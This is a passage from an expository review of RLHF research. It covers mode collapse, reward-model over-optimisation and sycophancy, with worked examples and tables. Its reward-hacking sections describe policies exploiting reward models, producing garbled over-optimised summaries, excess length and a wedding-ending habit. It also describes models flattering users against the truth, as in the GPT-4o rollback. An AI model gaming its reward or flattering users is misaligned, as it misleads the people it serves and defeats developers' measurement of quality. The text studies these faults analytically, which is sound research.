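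If the reference policy suggests each drink half the time, the first factor is one. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the policy suggests coffee 60 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or 57.7, so the policy suggests coffee 98.3 per cent of the time (57.7/58.7). It suggests tea in only about one response in 60, although 40 per cent of raters preferred tea.

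An uneven reference policy changes these figures:

| Reference policy's share for coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The column for β = 1 illustrates Xiao and colleagues' further point that, even when the objective doesn't exaggerate the majority, the policy reproduces the vote only if the reference policy gave the responses equal probability. Otherwise the penalty carries the reference policy's bias into the result. At the smaller values of β, the majority's choice dominates regardless of that bias.

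When the vote is closer, the penalty must be weaker to narrow the policy by the same amount. If preferences split 51 to 49 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the majority's choice a probability of 60 per cent at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01. With no penalty, that rises to 100 per cent, which Xiao and colleagues use as their opening example.

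Xiao and colleagues show that a better reward model wouldn't remove the distortion, because it remains even with an oracle reward, one that represents the raters' preferences exactly. Earlier work had blamed skewed outputs on reward models that overfit limited data, or on the attempt to describe many people's tastes with one score. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the distortion.

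They argue that stopping training early doesn't help either, since the run is still heading for a biased target. A policy moving from 50 per cent coffee to 98 per cent does pass through the right share, 60 per cent. But the votes and starting points differ between prompts, so the policy reaches the right share at a different time for each one, and no single stopping point would suit them all.

The argument assumes that a policy should reproduce the raters' vote, but whether it should depends on why they disagreed. If 60 per cent like coffee and 40 per cent like tea, a model that nearly always suggests coffee serves the second group badly. But if one response contains a subtle factual error that only 60 per cent of raters notice, a policy that matched the vote would give the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, which helps no one. In that case a developer wants the steep conversion of reward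 into probability. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns both cases the same reward gap of 0.405, so the reward does not distinguish differences in taste from mistakes in applying a shared standard.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the mismatch in trained models. They used PPO to train OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with standard RLHF, then computed the KL divergence between each policy and the distribution that its reward model implies. The divergence was 1.16 for OPT and 2.23 for Llama, and an alternative penalty designed to reproduce the votes reduced these to 0.68 and 1.57. Standard RLHF therefore did not reproduce the preferences in the reward model, but we can't determine from a single divergence how much of the gap came from exaggerated majorities, the reference policy's bias or imperfect training.

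### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the narrowing to the preference data. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. They infer that raters comparing two equally good responses will lean towards the more conventional one, which they call typicality bias.

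To put the idea into the RLHF objective, they need a measure of how typical a text is, and they use the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives it. The reward then splits into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ measures how well the response does the task, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

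The next step is to substitute this reward into the formula for the optimum. The noise term multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Since $\exp\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$ is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β, the two powers of the reference policy combine:

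$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

With no bias, γ is 1 and we have the ordinary optimum. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to such a power makes the large ones larger relative to the small ones.

Suppose the reference policy tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2, and the tuned policy's probabilities are the squares of these, rescaled to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If α is 0.4 and β is still 0.1, γ is 5 and the probabilities are about 97, 3 and 0.01 per cent. Without the typicality bias, the jokes would keep their original proportions. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tie-breaker, and expect it to matter most in creative writing and similar tasks, where many responses are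 about equally good.

The bias pushes the policy towards outputs that were already most likely under the reference policy, so it would reduce variety without giving the model a new way of writing.

### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They assembled 6,874 pairs in which two responses to the same prompt had the same correctness rating. They measured typicality with two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, then used a Bradley–Terry regression to estimate how well the difference in typicality predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

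The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, when one of two equally correct responses was more typical by one standard deviation, it had roughly a 59 or 60 per cent chance of being rated more helpful. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

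They also examined four other preference datasets with five smaller pretrained models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so better responses may simply have been more fluent. The results also do not reflect only human taste, since GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

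Even with matched pairs, the regression shows only that typicality predicts helpfulness beyond correctness, not that raters reward typicality for its own sake. One of two equally correct responses may be clearer or better organised, and a pretrained model may assign clear text a higher probability. Length may also matter, since the average probability per token can change as a text gets longer and raters may prefer more detailed answers.

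Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so α has to be divided by the response length first. For two responses of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.57 divided by 200, or about 0.003. With a β of 0.05, γ is then about 1.06, and a response twice as probable as another in the reference policy becomes about 2.1 times as probable. Without the conversion, γ would be 12.4, and the same response would wrongly appear to become about 5,400 times as probable.

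An exponent of 1.06 can have a large effect because small differences per token add up over a long text. For example, a reference policy might write half its 200-token responses in a plain style and half in an unusual one, with each unusual response less probable by 0.2 nats per token. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, the plain style would earn an extra 0.57 × 0.2, or 0.11 units of reward. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would use the plain style about ten times as often as the unusual one.

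Even this figure assumes that the reward model in training uses the same scale as the regression on HelpSteer ratings. A developer's reward model may use a different one, and β only has meaning relative to the reward scale. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality with pretrained models, while the reference policy in RLHF is usually the SFT model. If the two differ, their probabilities no longer combine into a single power, and the bias pulls the SFT model towards text that is likely under the pretrained model. The test therefore supports a positive α but does not establish the size of γ in any deployed model.

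### How training narrows a policy without a penalty

All of these results describe the optimum that training approaches when there is a penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies the path of training when the only goal is a high average reward. It reduces the problem to a direct choice among final outcomes, each with a probability $p_i$ and a reward $r_i$. The policy improves continuously by following the exact gradient, so neither poor exploration nor sampling noise can explain the result.

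Let the advantage $a_i$ be the difference between an outcome's reward and the policy's current average reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The equation multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because a policy that learns from its own samples gets more updates from the outcomes it produces more often. Suppose two outcomes each have a reward of 1, with probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, and the other 20 per cent are failures with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both successful outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. Their terms in the equation are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both have the same reward.

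A common outcome can increase its lead over a rare one even when its reward is slightly lower. Suppose the common outcome has a probability of 60 per cent and a reward of 0.9, the rare one has a probability of 10 per cent and a reward of 1, and the rest are failures with a reward of 0. The terms are now 0.156 for the common outcome and 0.036 for the rare one. So a policy can narrow towards a slightly worse outcome while its average reward rises.

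Sinha and colleagues' equation does not fully support their conclusions that collapse is inevitable and exponential, and that the starting values decide which outcome wins. In the example with tied rewards, the advantage of both successes equals the failure rate, so the drift slows towards zero as failures become rare and cannot remain exponential. In the example with unequal rewards, the average reward rises above 0.9 once failures are rare enough, so the common outcome's advantage turns negative and the better outcome begins to gain. The abstract describes the rate as linear in the difference between the two rewards, but in the theorem it also depends on the current probabilities.

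The result also doesn't carry over directly to standard RLHF, where a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy and the objective is no longer expected return alone. Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds despite KL regularisation, provided the objective remains expected return, but the penalty breaks that condition. They accept that the penalty opposes the collapse. Their analysis is most relevant to the training recipes for verifiable rewards that have dropped it.

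In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach either of two goals with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, found both goals early in training but ended with nearly all its samples at the goal with more paths. In another, they trained Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned language model, on puzzles with many valid solutions, using GRPO with a KL penalty. On a task about cause and effect, repeated sampling from the trained model recovered 16 per cent of the valid solutions, compared with 44 per cent when the model was trained instead with rewards scaled up for rare solutions. Ordinary GRPO therefore produced less variety than the model could be trained to produce, but the comparison does not show how much variety the model had before training.

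GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simpler test on a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it the same reward for either answer, as long as it used the right format. They trained it many times with a KL penalty, varying β and the random seed. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

This experiment fits poorly with GX-Chen and colleagues' account that collapse results from solving the objective correctly. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model hardly ever chose 2, the runs went well past the optimum, and any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction. The more likely cause is the random narrowing that Wang and colleagues found in their route-finding model. Their penalty counteracted it, but the values of β in the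 1-or-2 experiment evidently did not.

### How far real training follows the optimum

Developers stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum, so the optimum is a poor guide to the size of the most extreme effects. No training run makes one response $10^{43}$ times as likely as another. But the milder forms of collapse don't need long training. Moving from an even split between coffee and tea to 98.3 per cent coffee takes a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats leaves room for that change and several others like it.

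Experiments with learned rewards suggest that ordinary training can stop well short of collapsing the policy to one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, on real user requests with a reward model, then sampled ten responses to each open-ended prompt. After GRPO training, the average embedding distance between responses fell by about an eighth, from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct ideas per ten responses went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, and lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.41 to 0.50. RLOO, a related algorithm, gave similar results. The starting model had already been through post-training, so much of the narrowing may have happened earlier.

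The other reply is that a reward gap should change probabilities. If raters consistently find one explanation clearer than another, a policy that still gave both equally often would have learned nothing from their ratings. A loss of variety through these mechanisms is a fault only where the shift in probability is out of proportion to the difference in quality, and judging that requires a measure of quality other than the learned reward.

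The mechanisms do make different predictions about which responses should disappear:

| Mechanism | What favours a response | Two equally good responses, one more common in the reference | What should prevent the narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steep conversion of reward (GX-Chen and colleagues) | A higher reward, from any source | The ratio stays the same | A larger β, or smaller gaps in reward |
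| Majority amplification (Xiao and colleagues) | Support from more than half of raters, even for an unusual response | The ratio stays the same if the vote is even | A β near 1 with an even reference policy |
| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | A high probability under a pretrained model | The common response gains | Rewards that do not depend on raters' taste |
| Drift in unpenalised training (Sinha and colleagues) | Being common in the policy's own samples | The common response gains | A strong enough penalty |

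Varying β alone would not separate the effects in the first three rows, because each grows as β shrinks. Experiments with verifiable rewards separate them more cleanly. A program checks the answers instead of a rater, so majority amplification and typicality bias cannot explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 task or in Wang and colleagues' route-finding experiment. The equal rewards also rule out steep conversion, which leaves drift during training as the cause. Narrowing in a model trained on verifiable rewards is therefore not evidence for a bias in human preferences.

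For models trained on human preferences, the most informative prompts would be those on which most raters prefer the less conventional response. Amplifying the majority preference should then make the policy more unusual than its reference, while typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, should reduce the majority's lead. Prompts with evenly divided votes would not isolate typicality bias, because it already affects the votes. An even vote could mean that the fresher response was better but lost votes because it was unfamiliar.

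The two effects can also compound. Zhang and colleagues found preferences for the more familiar response of 54 to 62 per cent across their four additional datasets. Suppose a reward model learned only such a preference from a set of equally good pairs. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy would produce the familiar response 83 per cent of the time if the learned preference were 54 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time if it were 62 per cent.

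## When the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy can raise its score through features that don't improve its responses. Researchers call this reward exploitation, reward hacking or over-optimisation. The arguments for narrowing mostly rest on the assumption that the learned reward accurately reflects what raters want.

Exploitation and mode collapse are separate faults. Wang and colleagues' route-finding model collapsed to one route per pair of points, but those routes were valid. A policy that tailors its flattery to each user exploits its reward while giving widely varied responses. Exploitation can also ruin a text's coherence and style, which the usual diversity measures don't detect.

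### Why the reward is least reliable far from its training data

A reward model learns from labellers' comparisons of responses, so its scores are supported by data when it rates similar text. As training changes the policy, the policy begins to produce text unlike anything the labellers compared, and the reward model can only extrapolate. Training also reinforces responses that the reward model overrates and suppresses those it underrates, so the scores increasingly overstate the quality of the policy's responses.

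Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the mildest case, in which the score is a response's true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

When quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. But quality never falls as the score rises, so such noise can't explain a policy that gets worse with further training. A decline requires errors that grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model could learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after the extra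 length had stopped helping.

This loss of accuracy is hard to see in a policy that has moved only moderately. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7 per cent of pairs of summaries from the supervised model, but only 62.3 per cent of pairs from the RLHF policy. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8 to about 60 per cent, so the RLHF policy's summaries may just have been harder to tell apart.

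### The gold-model experiments

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" judge and defined its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

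They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was PPO. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, which had already been through SFT, the gold scores fit these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

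The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between best-of-$n$ and RL, and $b$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data, and $b$ shrank smoothly as they made the proxy larger. They fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on data up to $n$ = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions held up to $n$ = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL curve is purely empirical, and they note that it probably fails very close to the starting point.

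Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting score at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning (RL) peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses all its gains at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. So if an RL policy peaked at 20 nats, the curve implies that by about 148 nats it would be no better than the SFT model, although its proxy score would be far higher.

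A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The amount of comparison data mattered more than policy size, and proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that, at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty affected the gold score only by making the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so a developer watching that score would see an improvement that did not appear in the gold score.

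Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and one size of reward model. They also didn't measure diversity. Two policies with the same gold score at the same distance could still differ in how many kinds of response they give, and the route-finding experiments suggest that a penalty can help diversity. The finding does count against the idea that a penalty steers the policy towards better responses, because in these experiments it only limited how far the policy moved.

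Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model should help more, because the region where the reward model is reliable then moves with the policy. If the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve without running the experiment.

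### What later work confirms and revises

DPO can also over-optimise its reward, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset as the gold score. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. DPO's reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, but it comes from the same limited set of comparisons and goes wrong in the same way.

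Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a policy chooses among them using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Whatever the training method, its average gain in quality is at most

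$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further movement away from the reference can't raise the limit. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy room. Doubling the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score that each proxy could reach grew with the square root of log $M$, and with error-free labels this fit explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A fit on log $M$ alone did almost as well for the smallest proxy (0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

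The theory from Aouad and colleagues explains why gains level off, but it is less good at explaining why they reverse. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. The expected gold score then always equals the expected proxy score, so more optimisation never lowers the gold score on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw depends on a reward model with systematic errors, which every real one has. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of responses sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so developers can't adopt $\log(pM)$ as a safe limit for a PPO run.

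### What over-optimised text looks like

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised policies against an early version of their summarisation reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The published samples come from a policy at a KL divergence of about 250 nats, and summaries were limited to 48 tokens.

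In one example, a person's fridge has been broken for a month and the landlord has not repaired it. The over-optimised summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", continues with complaints about negative effects on the lease, and ends with swearing and a request for help. All eight published samples contain "???", "negatively effecting" and "pls", but each also conveys roughly what its post was about.

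This policy had entirely lost the reference model's style but still covered varied subject matter. Because the posts differ, it could still get a fairly high score on a measure of semantic diversity across prompts. Raters' taste for familiar wording doesn't explain the text, since misspellings such as "postponees" are very unlikely under any pretrained model. The policy had learned to produce strings that the reward model overrated and labellers disliked.

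In another case at OpenAI, researchers accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and it ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it had to continue. It usually got there by a plausible route, but at least once it inserted a section break and began a new story about a wedding. The sentiment classifier probably scored weddings higher than other happy events, so ending any story with one maximised the reward. The policy exploited the reward model and also collapsed to the same outcome across prompts, though its sentences remained fluent. This account is anecdotal, with no published measurements of how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

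The most common form of exploitation is probably excess length. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for human judges. The policy learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model, and after adjusting for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, so most of the improvement was real. But this task had a tight length limit, which chat lacks. Gao and colleagues mention that policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

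Later papers, such as *A Long Way to Go* (2023), study length correlations specifically. Correcting for length doesn't stop over-optimisation, which persisted and perhaps worsened when the 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms added a length correction to the training objective. In the same work, smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. A likely explanation is that length is one of the easiest features to learn, so a policy learns it first and turns to others if a developer blocks it.

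### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

The gold-model experiments measure only the proxy's errors relative to a gold model that is treated as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the possibility that human labels may not match what people actually want. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes answers less accurate, is an example of this problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against preference models then sometimes favoured agreement over truthfulness.

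ChatGPT's users saw the effect in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released an update on 25 April that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given too much influence to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

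On this account, the problem was what OpenAI chose to measure. Those ratings were real human approval, so a more accurate reward model would have rewarded flattery more reliably. Retraining it on fresh ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes such a bias worse. They consider a prompt that implies a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that don't. Let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the two groups, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy gives

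$$P^*(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant as before. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. With a strong penalty, this reduces to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If they lead by 0.2, which corresponds to a 55 per cent preference, and rewards don't vary within each group, the optimal policy agrees with the false belief at these rates:

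| Reference policy agrees | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of the time | 34% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 6.9% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues say that the amplification effectively disappears when the reference policy is confident of the right answer, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. In the lower row, this holds at β = 1 but not at β = 0.05, where a model that almost never endorsed the false belief ends up endorsing it more than a third of the time.

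When rewards vary within a group of responses, the group's average reward may not predict whether the optimal policy favours it. In a hypothetical case, every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 99 per cent of agreeing responses have 0.3 and the other 1 per cent, which are unusually charming, have 1.5. Agreeing responses therefore average only about 0.31. If the initial policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 agrees 46 per cent of the time, so sycophancy falls. At β = 0.1 it agrees more than 99 per cent of the time, nearly always with a charming response. A developer who tested only the stronger penalty, β = 1, would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

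Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level. The correction otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

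A sycophantic policy can exploit the reward model and still give varied answers. It gives opposite answers to two users with opposite beliefs, so it may score higher on across-prompt diversity than a policy that gives both users the same correct answer.

### A verbal habit traced to its reward

Laboratories rarely publish the origin of a particular mannerism, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why several GPT-5 models tended to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was larger by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per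 response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with its own reward signal. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to be higher for responses with creature words than for responses to the same task without them. The company applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the use of creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from prompts that asked for the personality to prompts that didn't.

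It also describes how later training could entrench the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. If the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, the KL penalty discourages the new policy from moving away from the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

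A KL penalty hardly restrains a habit like this, as with the earlier example of "Certainly!". If a word appears in one response in 100 instead of one in 1,000, and nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats.

### When a small divergence hides a large error

The gold-model curves suggest that a policy is fairly safe as long as it stays close to its reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. An error distribution has light tails if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy tails if it falls more slowly.

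Suppose a policy behaves exactly like its reference 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a response with a reward above 10,000. Suppose also that these extreme rewards are pure error, so the responses are no better than average. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding a reward $t$ is $1/t^2$, the reference gives such a response once in 100 million samples. Raising that share to 1 per cent adds about 0.13 nats of KL divergence from the reference and lifts the average reward to at least 100. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the same change adds about 100 nats.

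The heavy-tailed case also gets worse at higher thresholds. A policy that produces a response with a reward above 100 million once in every 1,000 responses has a divergence of about 0.03 nats and an average reward of at least 100,000. No positive β can prevent this, because the reward can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

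Such a policy would pass almost any test of similarity to the reference policy, because its style and variety would be identical in 99 responses out of 100. Its KL divergence would also be lower than in most successful RLHF runs. A small divergence is therefore good evidence that most of the reference policy's behaviour has survived, but it does not indicate whether the gain in reward reflects a real improvement.

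Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so the catastrophic case remains theoretical for RLHF so far. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, since such distributions are common elsewhere. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. Real reward models don't seem to meet both conditions, because Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell as their policies moved further from the starting model, which can't happen when both hold.

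## How much diversity is lost and whether the loss matters

The theory doesn't determine how much diversity is lost, because that depends on β, the scale of the rewards and how long training runs. Kirk and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the loss. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written summaries, then PPO with β at 0.05 against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For comparison, they also applied best-of-16 sampling to the SFT model, using the same reward model to choose.

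### The loss relative to the supervised model

RLHF greatly reduced LLaMA's per-prompt diversity in both wording and meaning, while the NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues ran similar experiments on OPT, another family of Meta models, at five sizes. These are the scores for three of them:

| OPT model | Measure | Per-prompt, SFT | Per-prompt, RLHF | Across-prompt, SFT | Across-prompt, RLHF |
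| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million parameters | EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| | Embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | EAD | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | Embedding distance | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen copies of the same summary would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06. The largest OPT model scored 0.07 after RLHF, so it was writing nearly the same summary every time.

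The smallest model lost nearly as much diversity, although its reward model gave a higher score to the summary people preferred only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A reward model this inaccurate can hardly pass on raters' preference for familiar text or exaggerate their majority views. Much of the loss in that run must have another cause, such as the drift during training that Wang and colleagues found in their route-finding model.

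Diversity across prompts fell much less, because the input posts differ. Kirk and colleagues still saw a small drop on LLaMA and took it as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards similar text whatever the input. The OPT scores support this less clearly, because the gap disappears at the largest model size.

On LLaMA, best-of-16 had about the same across-prompt diversity as the SFT model, or slightly more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone doesn't explain the drop in diversity under PPO. But best-of-16 moves the output less than 2 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model, and the PPO policy probably moved much further, so the two methods may differ mainly in how hard they optimise.

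Kirk and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, training LLaMA policies with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties gave lower per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries, although they had expected that a stronger penalty might trade some performance for diversity. They don't explain why. At β = 1 the optimal policy should stay fairly close to the SFT model unless the reward gaps are large, so these runs probably ended far from the optimum. In SuperHF and the route-finding experiment, a stronger penalty preserved more variety, so the effect of β seems to depend heavily on the training method, and a developer can't assume that raising it will help.

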